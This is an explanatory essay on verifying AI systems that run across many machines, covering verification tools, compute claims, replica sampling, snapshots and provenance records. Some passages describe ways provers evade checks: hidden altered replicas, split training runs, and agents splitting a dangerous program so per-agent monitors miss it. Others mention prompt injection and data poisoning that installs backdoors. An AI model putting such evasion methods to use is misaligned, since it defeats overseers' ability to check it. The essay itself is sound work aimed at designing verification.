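# Verifying AI systems that run on many machines and cannot be inspected from inside

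## What is being verified, and what counts as evidence?

AI verification means checking claims about an AI system without relying on the word of the people who built or run it. The claims may concern which model is answering, how its developer trained it, how much computing power the training took, or whether the model is safe. Customers, regulators, competitors and foreign governments all have reasons to want such checks, and most of them will never see inside the system.

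Suppose a developer publishes this statement about a language model, M:

1. We trained M by running code C on data D, and on no other data.
2. The training took 10^25 FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the usual unit for counting training compute.)
3. M, and only M, answers every request our customers send.
4. M will not help anyone build a biological weapon.

M runs on thousands of chips in several data centres. A customer can type a question and read the reply. The developer will not share M's weights, the learned numbers that together with the code determine its outputs. The developer, the model and the statement are invented, but real customers and regulators are in much the same position.

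This form of the problem dates to a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors developed the workshop's ideas into *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). Their starting point was that many AI organisations had adopted ethics principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the organisations kept to them. The group wanted verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true people can assess using evidence and argument. Many real claims don't meet this standard. One of the group's sample claims, that a developer will act "in a way that aligns with society's interests", is so vague that it is hard to think of a finding that would count against it.

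AI verification had become a research field by 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes it as recently emerged and points to three major works from 2024 and 2025 that set out its open problems. One of them, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), draws on 18 expert interviews to examine how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. In May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers met at a workshop on the subject alongside a large computer-security conference, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI. The tools are still immature. In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judges that a treaty to pause training today would probably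 mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

In this field, the prover is the party making a claim about an AI system, and the verifier is the party that wants to check the claim without having to trust the prover. The same party can hold both roles. An AI company is the prover towards its customers and can be the verifier towards the cloud provider whose chips it rents. A disclosure is anything the prover states or hands over as evidence, from a published report to a file of model weights.

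### Four kinds of claim

The developer's statement contains four kinds of claim. The claim that M answers every request is about identity, meaning which model runs. The claim that C and D produced M is about history. The 10^25 FLOP figure is a claim about resources, and the refusal to help with weapons is a claim about behaviour. Proving one of these claims does not prove the others, though they are easy to confuse.

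Proof that M wrote every reply does not show where M's weights came from. They may have been trained on pirated books or stolen from a competitor. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) makes the same point about a saved model's digital fingerprint, which authenticates the file but reveals nothing about how it was produced. Verifying M's training is also not enough to show that M wrote the replies, because a developer can train M exactly as described and then send a tenth of its traffic to a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives this sort of secret substitution, by a routing service that wants to save money, as one reason users today cannot tell which model has replied.

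Claims about resources and history overlap a little. A complete and true record of M's training shows how many operations the training took. It does not show what else the developer's chips were doing, so a claim about total compute needs separate evidence. Nobody can infer a training history from an amount of compute, because the same electricity meter reading is compatible with training M on D, training M on other data, and training a different model of similar size. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a study of how far a power meter can expose hidden work, has to assume that the declared computation ran, because the meter cannot confirm it.

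Most people care about behaviour, and proving the other three claims does little to establish it. A verifier might establish that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, or that it scored below a threshold on a test for dangerous knowledge. As Baker and colleagues point out, somebody would still have to show that the limit addresses the danger. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* attributes this to a general tension between narrow properties, which are easier to verify, and broad ones such as safety, which are of greater interest to society. Inspecting the model from inside would not settle the matter either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes current interpretability methods, which are used to understand a model's inner workings, as inadequate for reliably verifying those workings to other parties.

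In practice, the four claims depend on one another. If an independent laboratory tests M for dangerous behaviour, the result is useful to a customer only if M is the model serving that customer. A proof of identity shows that the laboratory's result applies to the model running in the data centre, but it doesn't improve the test.

### Evidence as a ratio

An observation supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

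likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the claim is true) ÷ P(observation, if the claim is false)

By Bayes's rule, the odds on the claim after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

A reassuring safety report is weak evidence that a model is safe if a developer with an unsafe model would be almost as likely to publish one. Say a developer with a safe model would publish such a report with a probability of 95%, and a developer with an unsafe model and a product to sell might do so with a probability of 90%. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, and a longer report will not raise it much if both developers would write it.

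Random checks can do a great deal better. Suppose the developer keeps a record of every request and reply, and the verifier picks k records at random and checks each one properly. If a fraction p of the records is false, all k checks pass with probability (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks, which catch misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence, however much traffic the data centre handles. If every honest record passes, the ratios work out as follows:

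| Share of records that are false | Chance that all 3,200 checks pass | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 25 |
| 0.01% | 73% | 1.4 |
| 0.001% | 97% | 1.03 |

A verifier who began at even odds between full honesty and 0.1% misreporting ends at about 96% for honesty. One who began at 10% for honesty ends at about 73%. If the developer instead falsifies one record in ten thousand, the same 3,200 checks provide almost no evidence, and the verifier would need about 32,000 to reach a likelihood ratio of 25 again. The strength of a check therefore depends on the particular lie the verifier is testing for.

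Cryptographers call the two halves of the ratio completeness and soundness. Completeness is the guarantee that an honest prover passes, and soundness is the guarantee that a cheating prover rarely does. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a form of evidence about training that would have perfect completeness. It would also limit the chance of successful cheating, to a degree that depends on how much computation goes into preparing the evidence. A good check needs both properties, since a failure proves little if honest provers often fail, and so does a pass if cheaters often pass.

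Some disclosures offer no useful ratio. A disclosure is unfalsifiable for a given verifier when no test open to that verifier would be likely to come out differently if the disclosure were false. Vagueness is one of several causes, and limited access is another. For a customer with only a chat window, the sentence "we trained M on D, and on no other data" is close to unfalsifiable, but an inspector who has D and copies of M saved partway through training could rerun a stretch of the training and might catch a lie. An unfalsifiable disclosure may still be true, and honest developers have good reason to want better tests because they may have no other way to show that it is.

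### Five ways of producing evidence

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, calculated by a public rule. Changing any bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and for a good hash nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. A verifier who has the hash of M's weights from the day of a safety test can hash a file received a year later and check whether it is the same. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a system for recording what went into a training run, relies on this comparison to detect tampering. The verifier needs the file to calculate its hash, so customers of a hosted model, who never receive the file, cannot do this check themselves.

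A commitment is a published value that binds the prover to data it keeps hidden. In the simplest version, the developer publishes the hash of D today. If a court asks for the data two years later, no other dataset will match the hash. Where outsiders could guess the data, the developer mixes in a random string before hashing, so that they can't confirm a guess by hashing it. Cankaya and colleagues propose that devices hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an auditor could later pick a hash and demand the data behind it. A commitment stops the prover from changing the data later, but the prover may have committed to false data in the first place.

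A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For M, the statement might be that some set of weights matches the published commitment, and that running M's code on those weights and the customer's prompt gives the reply the customer received. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. The obstacle has been the amount of computation required. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead of one recent prototype at about 72 times per chip, compared with ordinary serving of the same model.

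In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded, and a verifier checks the signature remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how this works on NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip. The manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, the chip verifies its own signed firmware at start-up, and another protected processor checks the resulting attestation. The verifier then has to trust the manufacturer instead of the developer. Whatever a verifier must trust without further proof is called the root of trust, and it includes the signature scheme. If the scheme breaks, others can forge its signatures, and an attestation that relies on it loses most of its value as evidence. This is a current concern. In December 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #197* that US agencies and several large technology companies were urging a rapid move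 to post-quantum cryptography, meaning schemes designed to withstand quantum computers.

Recomputation is the most conventional of the five. The verifier reruns all or part of the claimed computation on a machine it trusts and compares the results. This requires no new mathematics and no trust in the prover's chips, but the prover must allow the weights onto the trusted machine. Two honest runs must also produce matching results, and they often don't on AI hardware.

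### Why honest runs disagree

Computers round. A number in the common 32-bit format has 24 binary digits of precision, and near 100,000,000 the numbers that the format can represent lie 8 apart. There is no 100,000,001 among them, so the machine rounds that sum back to 100,000,000. The order of operations then changes the answer:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

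In exact arithmetic both lines give 1. A language model computes each word through many long sums. An AI chip splits each sum among many small processors and combines the pieces in an order that can vary with the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests being processed. The results usually differ only in the last digits, but when two candidate words are nearly tied, that can change which one is chosen, and every later word builds on that choice. FAR.AI's account of the *AViD Workshop 2026* describes another source of variation in mixture-of-experts models, which pass each piece of text to a few of their many sub-networks and may not choose the same ones twice. Variation from any of these sources is called nondeterminism.

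Training makes numerical differences between runs worse, because each step starts from the rounded result of the previous step. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, therefore counts numerically different runs as honest, provided each follows the declared procedure.

If a verifier reruns the computation and reproduces the claimed result bit for bit, that is still excellent evidence for the claim. A mismatch is much weaker evidence of cheating, because an honest prover would often produce one too. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* concludes that no independent party can recompute a model and detect tampering from a mismatched hash.

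One option is to accept results that are close but not identical. Suppose that, with some tolerance, an honest run passes 99% of the time and a developer who serves a cheaper, compressed copy of M passes 60% of the time. A single pass is weak evidence, since it is only 1.65 times as likely from an honest run as from the compressed copy, but for twenty independent passes the ratio would exceed 20,000. Repeating the test does not catch a deviation small enough to stay within the tolerance every time, and a prover can search for such deviations. Cankaya and colleagues consider this exploitable freedom in nondeterministic outputs an important problem for anyone who replays the computation.

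The alternative is bitwise reproducibility, which means that a computation gives exactly the same bits on different hardware. Engineers have to fix the order of the operations and how each one is rounded, which usually slows the computation. According to FAR.AI, a prototype that Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented at the May 2026 workshop overcomes the nondeterminism problem for recomputing a model's replies. If rerunning the declared computation always gives the same bits, a single differing bit is strong evidence that the prover did not run it.

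## What changes when the system runs on many machines?

Recomputation can show whether one machine ran one computation correctly, but a commercial AI model runs on many machines. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an account of faults that degraded its Claude models, describes one such system. The models are too large for single chips, so Anthropic splits them across tens of chips or more. It uses three kinds of hardware, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and customers reach the models through Anthropic's own service or two cloud platforms.

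A popular model may need thousands of replicas, which are complete running copies of the model, and software called a load balancer assigns each request to one of them. A large training run also occupies thousands of chips for many days, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and a developer can divide one run among several data centres.

Agents add more parts to the system. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent as a fixed language model connected to a general computing device by software called a harness. The model requests a program, the device runs it, and the output becomes part of the text the model reads next. An agent may also keep notes, search stored documents and send messages to other agents.

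### Drawing the boundary

When an AI system runs on many machines, "the system" could mean the weights file, one replica, the whole fleet, or the fleet with its tools. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) describes a distributed system as a finite set of processes and a finite set of channels that carry messages between them. Based on this definition, a verifier can define the system's boundary with two lists. The first names the machines and programs that count as part of the system, and the second names every channel through which they exchange information with each other or with the outside.

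Where to draw the system's boundary depends on the claim being verified. If the developer says that only M answers its customers, the load balancer must be inside the boundary, since it could send some requests elsewhere. If the claim is that M will not help with weapons, the tools and the document store must be inside too. For a claim about total compute, the list of machines must include every chip the developer can use.

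The prover usually supplies these lists, so the verifier also has to check that they are complete. Cankaya and colleagues draw their boundary at the links between a data centre and the outside world, and they have to assume the building is physically monitored so that no traffic leaves by another route. Baker and colleagues consider a tighter boundary, with taps on the connections of individual chips. This would reveal more of the computation, but those connections carry terabytes per second and would be very difficult to tap. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to reach, but tapping them reveals less.

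### Why local checks do not add up

Some claims about a system can be established by checking each machine separately. If each of 10,000 replicas holds the published weights, then all of them do. Safety can't be established this way, as Franco and Gershenson prove with a small example. Agent A sends the number 7 to agent B and stops. Agent B runs a dangerous program if it receives a 7, and otherwise stops at once. When the agents are tested alone, A never runs anything, and B stops whatever the prompt. When they are connected, B runs the dangerous program.

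A list of approved agents does not solve this. Suppose a second pair does the same with the number 8. Each sender is harmless with the other pair's receiver, so a list that permits every safe pairing must include all four agents. It then also permits the two dangerous pairings.

Franco and Gershenson then split the dangerous program across two agents. One runs a harmless scrambling step, and the other runs a program that unscrambles the result and finishes the work. Neither program is equivalent to the dangerous one, so a monitor on each agent would allow both, even if it could recognise the dangerous program perfectly. A single monitor that could read both agents' records would at least have access to the evidence, but the agents may belong to different companies.

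*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) reaches a similar result for capabilities. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal alone may reach it together when the goal requires two capabilities at once. A map of pairwise links between capabilities cannot represent that dependency.

These proofs use agents built to make the point, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Engineers know it from ordinary software, where patches that pass validation separately can misbehave together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) gives a parallel for AI agents. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, does more damage when untrusted outside content is combined with privileged tools. Links between agents can also appear without anyone's approval. In a July 2026 hacking incident, one agent opened a message board that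 about 1,200 agents came to use. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of models can give very different outputs when only the order in which they deliberate changes. It also calls the pattern of connections the primary determinant of safety, but the three failure modes it demonstrates are not enough to establish that.

An undeclared link can also make claims about resources misleading. Suppose a rule limits any training run to 10^25 FLOP, and five sites each report a separate run of 4 × 10^24. Inspectors confirm all five figures. But if the sites used a hidden connection to train one model together, that single run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a similar reason to doubt that verifiers could classify workloads by size: a single operator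 can break a large workload into smaller, innocent-looking ones.

The verifier could try to examine the whole collection as one large agent. Franco and Gershenson show that this works in principle for finite agents, but each added agent multiplies the number of cases. If one agent can be in 1,000 states, ten agents can be in 10^30 combinations of states.

### How many replicas to inspect

Even a claim that adds up across replicas is expensive to check on all of them, so a verifier will usually take a sample. Suppose the fleet has N replicas, the prover has altered m of them, and the verifier inspects n different replicas at random. The first altered replica escapes if it is among the N − n that nobody inspects, which has probability (N − n)/N. If it escapes, N − n − 1 uninspected places remain among N − 1, so the second escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for all m:

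P(miss all) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)

If a verifier randomly inspects n of N replicas, and m of the N are altered, the probability that the sample includes no altered replicas is close to (1 − n/N)^m when m is small compared with both N and the number left uninspected. With 10,000 replicas, 10 altered and 300 inspected, this is 0.97^10, or about 74%. A clean inspection is therefore only about 1.36 times as likely from an honest fleet as from the altered one. A verifier who initially thought the two equally likely would raise the probability that the fleet is honest from 50% to 58%.

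| Altered replicas out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 inspections miss them all | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | about 300 |
| 10 | 74% | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 97% | 9,500 |

When the sample is a small part of the fleet, the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered replica is roughly 3 divided by the altered share. As with the random checks on records, the size of the fleet hardly matters if that share stays the same. But if the number of altered replicas stays the same, a larger fleet needs many more inspections. With ten altered replicas among 100,000, a 95% chance of finding at least one would take about 26,000 inspections. A prover that needs only a few dishonest machines can therefore hide them more easily in a larger fleet.

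The formula assumes that the verifier chooses the sample, that an inspection always detects an altered replica, and that the list of replicas is complete. The verifier cannot select a machine that is missing from the list.

Customers who sample servers by sending requests also can't assume that each request is an independent draw. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic initially sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong kind of server. If 300 requests were independent draws, they would all miss the fault about 9% of the time. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request had gone to a wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. In the extreme case where a whole conversation stays on one server, 300 requests in one conversation amount to a single draw and miss the fault 99.2% of the time.

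### Checks that expire

An inspector can confirm the weights on every replica on Monday, but the operator can load different weights on Tuesday, so the result applies only to the time of the inspection. Honest operators also change their systems often, so a verifier can't treat every change as a sign of cheating.

The same fault shows how fast a result can go out of date. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. No one could have predicted this by inspecting the servers on 28 August, because the change was in how traffic flowed between them. Anthropic took weeks to trace the problem even with full access to its machines.

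Inspecting the model does not reveal changes to other parts of the system. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* notes that operators can update the documents a deployed model searches without changing the model, and often do so continuously. The paper also describes how GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers on one benchmark fell from 84% to 51% over three months, which made the earlier score a poor guide to the later service. Users had no public changelog and could not return to the earlier version.

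Surprise checks help, and the sampling arithmetic also applies to time. If the prover runs altered software for one hour a day, a check at a random moment has a 1/24 chance of catching it. Thirty such checks have about a 28% chance of all missing it, and it takes about 71 to have a 95% chance of catching it. If the prover knows the schedule, it can avoid detection by restoring the declared software before each check.

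Unlike an inspection, a continuous record can be checked later. The traffic hashes that Cankaya and colleagues propose would force the prover to decide whether to cheat before it knows which moments the verifier will check. The drawback is that the prover must store the underlying data for as long as it may have to answer questions about it.

### Why nobody sees the whole system at once

Suppose a treaty allows a developer to keep exactly one copy of a dangerous model, and the developer is moving it from Oslo to Madrid. An inspector in Oslo records the copy at 10:00, the transfer takes place at 10:05, and an inspector in Madrid records the copy at 10:10. Both records are accurate, but together they show two copies. If the Madrid inspector looks at 10:00 and the Oslo inspector at 10:10, their records are again accurate but together show none.

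Chandy and Lamport illustrated this problem with a token that passes between two processes. They compared the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The sky is too wide for one picture, so several photographers must each capture part of it, and they cannot all press the shutter at the same instant.

Their solution needs no shared clock. One machine records its own state and then sends a special message, called a marker, along each outgoing channel before it sends anything else. When another machine receives its first marker, it records its own state at once and sends markers along its own outgoing channels in the same way. It then logs the messages that arrive on each of its other incoming channels until a marker arrives on that channel, and the logged messages count as in transit.

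The method prevents double counting by requiring channels that deliver messages in order. The snapshot contains one copy of the model whether Oslo records its state before or after sending it. If Oslo records its state first, the marker reaches Madrid before the model does, and Madrid records its state without the model. If Oslo sends the model first, the model arrives before the marker, and Madrid records it as present or in transit.

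The state a snapshot records may never have occurred. Chandy and Lamport prove only that the system could have passed through it between the start and end of the recording. That is enough to detect a stable property, which is one that stays true once it becomes true, such as "this model has been copied outside the building." "No unapproved model is running" is not stable, so snapshots could miss a violation that began and ended between recordings.

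The algorithm also relies on every machine to record its own state honestly and on a complete list of channels. A verifier facing a dishonest prover cannot assume either. *Impossibility Results for Byzantine-Tolerant State Observation, Synchronization, and Graph Computation Problems* (Kshemkalyani and Misra, 2025) examines snapshots, among other problems, in systems where some machines may lie and messages may take any length of time to arrive.

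Reliable timing makes it easier to establish what happened across machines. With a shared clock and full histories, machines can reconstruct an exact snapshot without exchanging messages, according to *The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks* (2013). *Detecting Causality in the Presence of Byzantine Processes* (Misra and Kshemkalyani, 2023) proves that the order of events can be established even when some processes lie, provided the system is synchronous, meaning that message delays have a known limit. A verifier therefore benefits from having its own clock at the boundary. In Cankaya and colleagues' scheme, both parties can timestamp each hash on arrival, at practically the same time, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover's clock.

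### When distribution helps the verifier

When an AI system runs on many machines, the chips that share the work have to communicate, and a verifier can measure that traffic. Baker and colleagues sketch a protocol in which network taps log random samples of everything that enters or leaves the AI chips. A verifier can also check whether the traffic fits the layout the operator declares. If the operator says that one group of chips holds the early layers of a model and another group the later ones, data should flow in one direction between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests enforcing this one-way flow with custom network equipment, but leaves open how easily an operator could fake it. Encryption between chips can hide what the traffic contains. A tap at the edge of the building makes it harder to get the results of a hidden computation out,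 but does not directly stop the computation.

More machines can also mean more observers. If one observer may lie, two conflicting reports don't show which is true, but with three reports the two honest observers outvote the liar. *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (2026) proves a general version. If up to t observers may lie, the honest ones can reconstruct the full state only when their observations overlap at least 2t + 1 times. A sound verdict then needs certificates from at least t + 1 observers who have reconstructed the full state, so that at least one of them is honest.

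Ten thousand replicas under one operator are not independent sources of evidence, because one decision can make all of them give false answers. Replicas under separate operators provide better evidence. In the 2025 fault, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a customer who sent the same prompts through several services might have noticed a difference. Anthropic says users' reports helped it isolate its bugs, which its own evaluations had missed. But comparing platforms cannot expose a change that the developer makes on all of them. For that, the verifier needs a party with its own records and no reason to protect the developer, such as a cloud company whose bills show how many chips the developer rented and for how long.

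## What do provenance records and source code establish?

Outsiders mostly depend on a developer's own records to learn what it ran on rented chips, because the cloud company's bills do not show this. A provenance record is a set of signed statements about how a file was made, including the data and code that went into it. Source code is the human-written program text behind a system. Engineers already rely on both for ordinary software, and checking a signed record takes almost no computing compared with repeating a training run.

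### How a provenance record works

The basic tool is the digital signature. A signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer's software combines the private key with a file's hash to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the file. Nobody knows a practical way to forge a signature without the private key.

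A record for M, the model in the example, might contain four signed statements. The letters d, c, k and f stand for hashes.

| Step | Who signs | Signed statement |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The data team | The files of D have hash d |
| Training | The training cluster | Running code c on data d produced checkpoint k |
| Conversion | The deployment software | Compressing checkpoint k produced file f |
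| Release | The developer | File f is the model we sell as M |

An inspector who receives the deployed file hashes it and gets f. The conversion statement links f to k, and the training statement links k to c and d. If someone has since removed a book from D, the inspector will find that D no longer hashes to d.

Most models consist of several files, such as weights, settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition, recommends listing the hashes of all the files in one manifest and signing the manifest. If each file were signed separately, an attacker could pair genuine weights with a genuine but outdated settings file, and every signature would still be valid.

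The guide distinguishes integrity claims (this file has this hash), provenance claims (this process produced it from these inputs) and property claims (it achieved this test score). It qualifies all of them with "as attested by identity A".

### What a public log adds

Signatures stop outsiders from altering the record, but the developer holds the keys and can sign a new version. Suppose the developer signs a statement in March giving the hash of a model's training data. In October, a publisher sues over pirated books in that data. The developer then signs a second statement, backdated to March, with the hash of a dataset without the books. The developer shows the court only this second statement, which has a valid signature.

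An append-only log would expose the switch. The simplest kind is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous entry. If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 41. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested such a logging tool with 2,000 random edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings. The tool flagged them all, as the design guarantees. But as Nakrani acknowledges, anyone who controls the storage can recalculate the whole chain after a change. To detect that, an outsider needs a copy of the chain's final hash from before the change.

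Public logs usually arrange their entries in a tree. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one root hash covers the whole log. To prove that a log of a billion entries includes a particular entry, the operator supplies about 30 other hashes, and the reader uses them to recalculate the root.

*Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, describes how to sign models. The training software obtains a certificate that ties a signing key to the identity of a developer or an automated job, and the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and proof of the log entry accompanies the model. A company can watch the log for models that a rogue employee has signed in its name.

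A dishonest log operator could still show different versions of the log to different readers. In June 2026 the IETF, an internet standards body, published RFC 9943, a design for logs of signed statements in which everyone with access must see the same entries in the same order. Independent witnesses can enforce this rule by comparing and countersigning the root hashes. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, which announced a redesign of the project's public log, listed witnessing as a feature still to come.

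In the lawsuit, a log would show both the March and October statements, but the March statement, like any commitment, could have been false from the start. The IETF states that logging makes dishonest signers accountable but does not prevent them from lying.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on the training statement proves that someone with access to the cluster's private key signed the sentence "running code c on data d produced checkpoint k", but not that this run took place. A developer who trained M on D and a pirated library could sign the same sentence, and the signature would still be valid.

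Signing can still provide some evidence if fear of exposure deters liars from doing it. Suppose an honest developer has a 95% chance of signing, while a dishonest one who fears exposure has only a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 1.9. If nobody could expose the lie, the dishonest developer would have no reason to hesitate, and the ratio would fall towards 1. CoSAI relies on this kind of deterrence, since users decide which signers to trust and can withdraw that trust after a false claim. The approach suits claims that somebody will eventually test, but a claim about secret training data may never be tested.

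An honest signer can also sign something false. In early 2026, attackers compromised a component used to build LiteLLM, a software library for calling AI models, and published a version that stole passwords and cloud credentials. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, the malicious release had valid signatures because the legitimate build system had produced it.

Signing lets users detect weights that were altered in transit, for example by a hacked download site, if they check the signature against the identity they expect. CoSAI advises signing as soon as training ends, because a signature first added at publication would not reveal changes an insider made in between.

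### Signing standards and bills of materials in 2026

Google (2023) proposed applying two tools from ordinary software, Sigstore and a standard called SLSA, to machine-learning models. An industry group then developed a common signature format that covers model files of any type and size with one signed manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

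A signature on a file mostly establishes who published it and that nobody has altered it since. Maruseac and colleagues still hope to add details such as training data sources and hardware, and Sigstore describes trusted provenance for training as a future step.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) deals with the build process. Its *Build* track has four levels, starting at level 0, which guarantees nothing. Level 1 requires a record of how the producer built the package, which helps catch mistakes. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign the record, which guards against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened platform, which guards against tampering during the build. Version 1.2 also grades how well a project protects the history of its source code. If M's training met level 3, a customer would no longer have to trust every engineer on the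 team. The customer would still have to trust whoever ran the platform, and so would gain little if the developer ran it.

A bill of materials for an AI model lists its components, which can include datasets, earlier models and software packages. SPDX and CycloneDX are two common formats, and the IETF design accepts both as signed statements. An omission is harder to catch than a false entry. A scan of the software may find an unlisted package, but an unlisted dataset is not obvious from the model's weights.

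*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* identifies four properties that current AI systems lack: traceability, versioning, observability and verifiability.

Traceability is the ability to list and verify everything that went into a file and everything derived from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to those models. Bills of materials describe single items but do not show how they derive from one another. These relationships are also complicated, since a model trained to imitate another depends on both that model and the text used for imitation.

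Versioning means being able to pin every part of a system to a compatible, recoverable version. A document search index, for example, works properly only with the model that produced its entries. A signed record for a model does not show which index, instructions or filters the operator combined with it at a given time.

Observability means being able to notice a change in behaviour and find its cause. In the paper's example, a system's answers get worse during two weeks in which its operator changed the search index, a filter and the standing instructions. Response times and error rates look normal, so the operator can't tell which change was responsible. The paper proposes tagging every reply with the versions of all the components that produced it. An outsider could use these tags too, though the operator would still write them.

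A file is verifiable, in the paper's sense, if anyone can confirm, without trusting its producer, that it is what the producer claims. Trained models normally lack this property, though ordinary software can have it.

### Rebuilding from source

A compiler translates source code into instructions a machine can run. If engineers remove incidental differences, such as a build date stored in the file, the same source and tools will always produce the same bits, which is called a reproducible build. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare its hash with that of the official build. If an attacker added code to the official build, the hashes will differ.

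Training turns code and data into weights much as a compiler turns source code into a program. But because of rounding, rerunning training with the same code and data normally gives different weights. To rerun M's training, the verifier would also need all of D and enough chips to perform 10^25 FLOP. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, that would occupy 10,000 chips for about 29 days.

Some steps around training are repeatable, though. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* suggests checking these by comparing hashes and reserving other methods for the training run itself. In M's record, an inspector with checkpoint k could repeat the compression and check whether it produces f. The training statement would then be the main one the inspector still had to trust.

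### Thompson's compiler

A reproducible build shows that a program matches its source code only if the compiler is honest. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" (1984). His attack works as follows:

1. The attacker changes a compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
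2. The attacker adds another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the installed compiler still adds the secret password. If a suspicious user rebuilds the compiler from its clean source, the installed compiler puts both changes back. Other people who start from the same compromised compiler will get the same bits, so comparing their builds won't expose the changes. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code makes a program safe to use if you don't trust the people who produced it and its tools.

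David A. Wheeler developed the best-known reply, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It uses a second compiler T, from a different origin, to check a suspect compiler A with source code S.

1. Compile S with T. The result, A1, has different bits from A because T translates differently, but it should behave as S specifies.
2. Compile S with A1 to get A2.
3. Compare A2 with A.

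If A contains no hidden code and was built by compiling S with an earlier copy of itself, A and A2 should be identical, because both are translations of S by a compiler that behaves as S specifies. If A contains Thompson's attack and T does not, A2 will lack the hidden code and the bits will differ. Wheeler applied the method to several compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and it detected the corruption.

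The method requires compilation to be repeatable, and it fails if T hides the same attack. T can have ordinary bugs, as long as they don't affect this compilation. A verifier can also repeat the test with other compilers, and an attacker would then have to corrupt all of them in matching ways. I find this a convincing answer to Thompson's specific attack, but it only shows that A matches S, so somebody still has to read S.

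Diverse double-compiling has no counterpart for trained models, because training is not normally repeatable. Training also makes tampering easier to hide, because an attacker can corrupt the data without touching the training code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* cites an experiment in which corrupting 0.01% of the training data for one type of model was enough to install a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger.

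### What an AI system's source code reveals

If the developer hands over all the code and settings for M's service, but not the weights or the data, the amount of code is itself a problem. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* measured a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI and found about 392 million lines of code, including their dependencies. One person reading 1,000 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need about 196 years to read it all. The verifier also needs evidence that the data centre runs this code, which signed reports from the chips may provide.

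If both problems were solved, the code would answer several questions:

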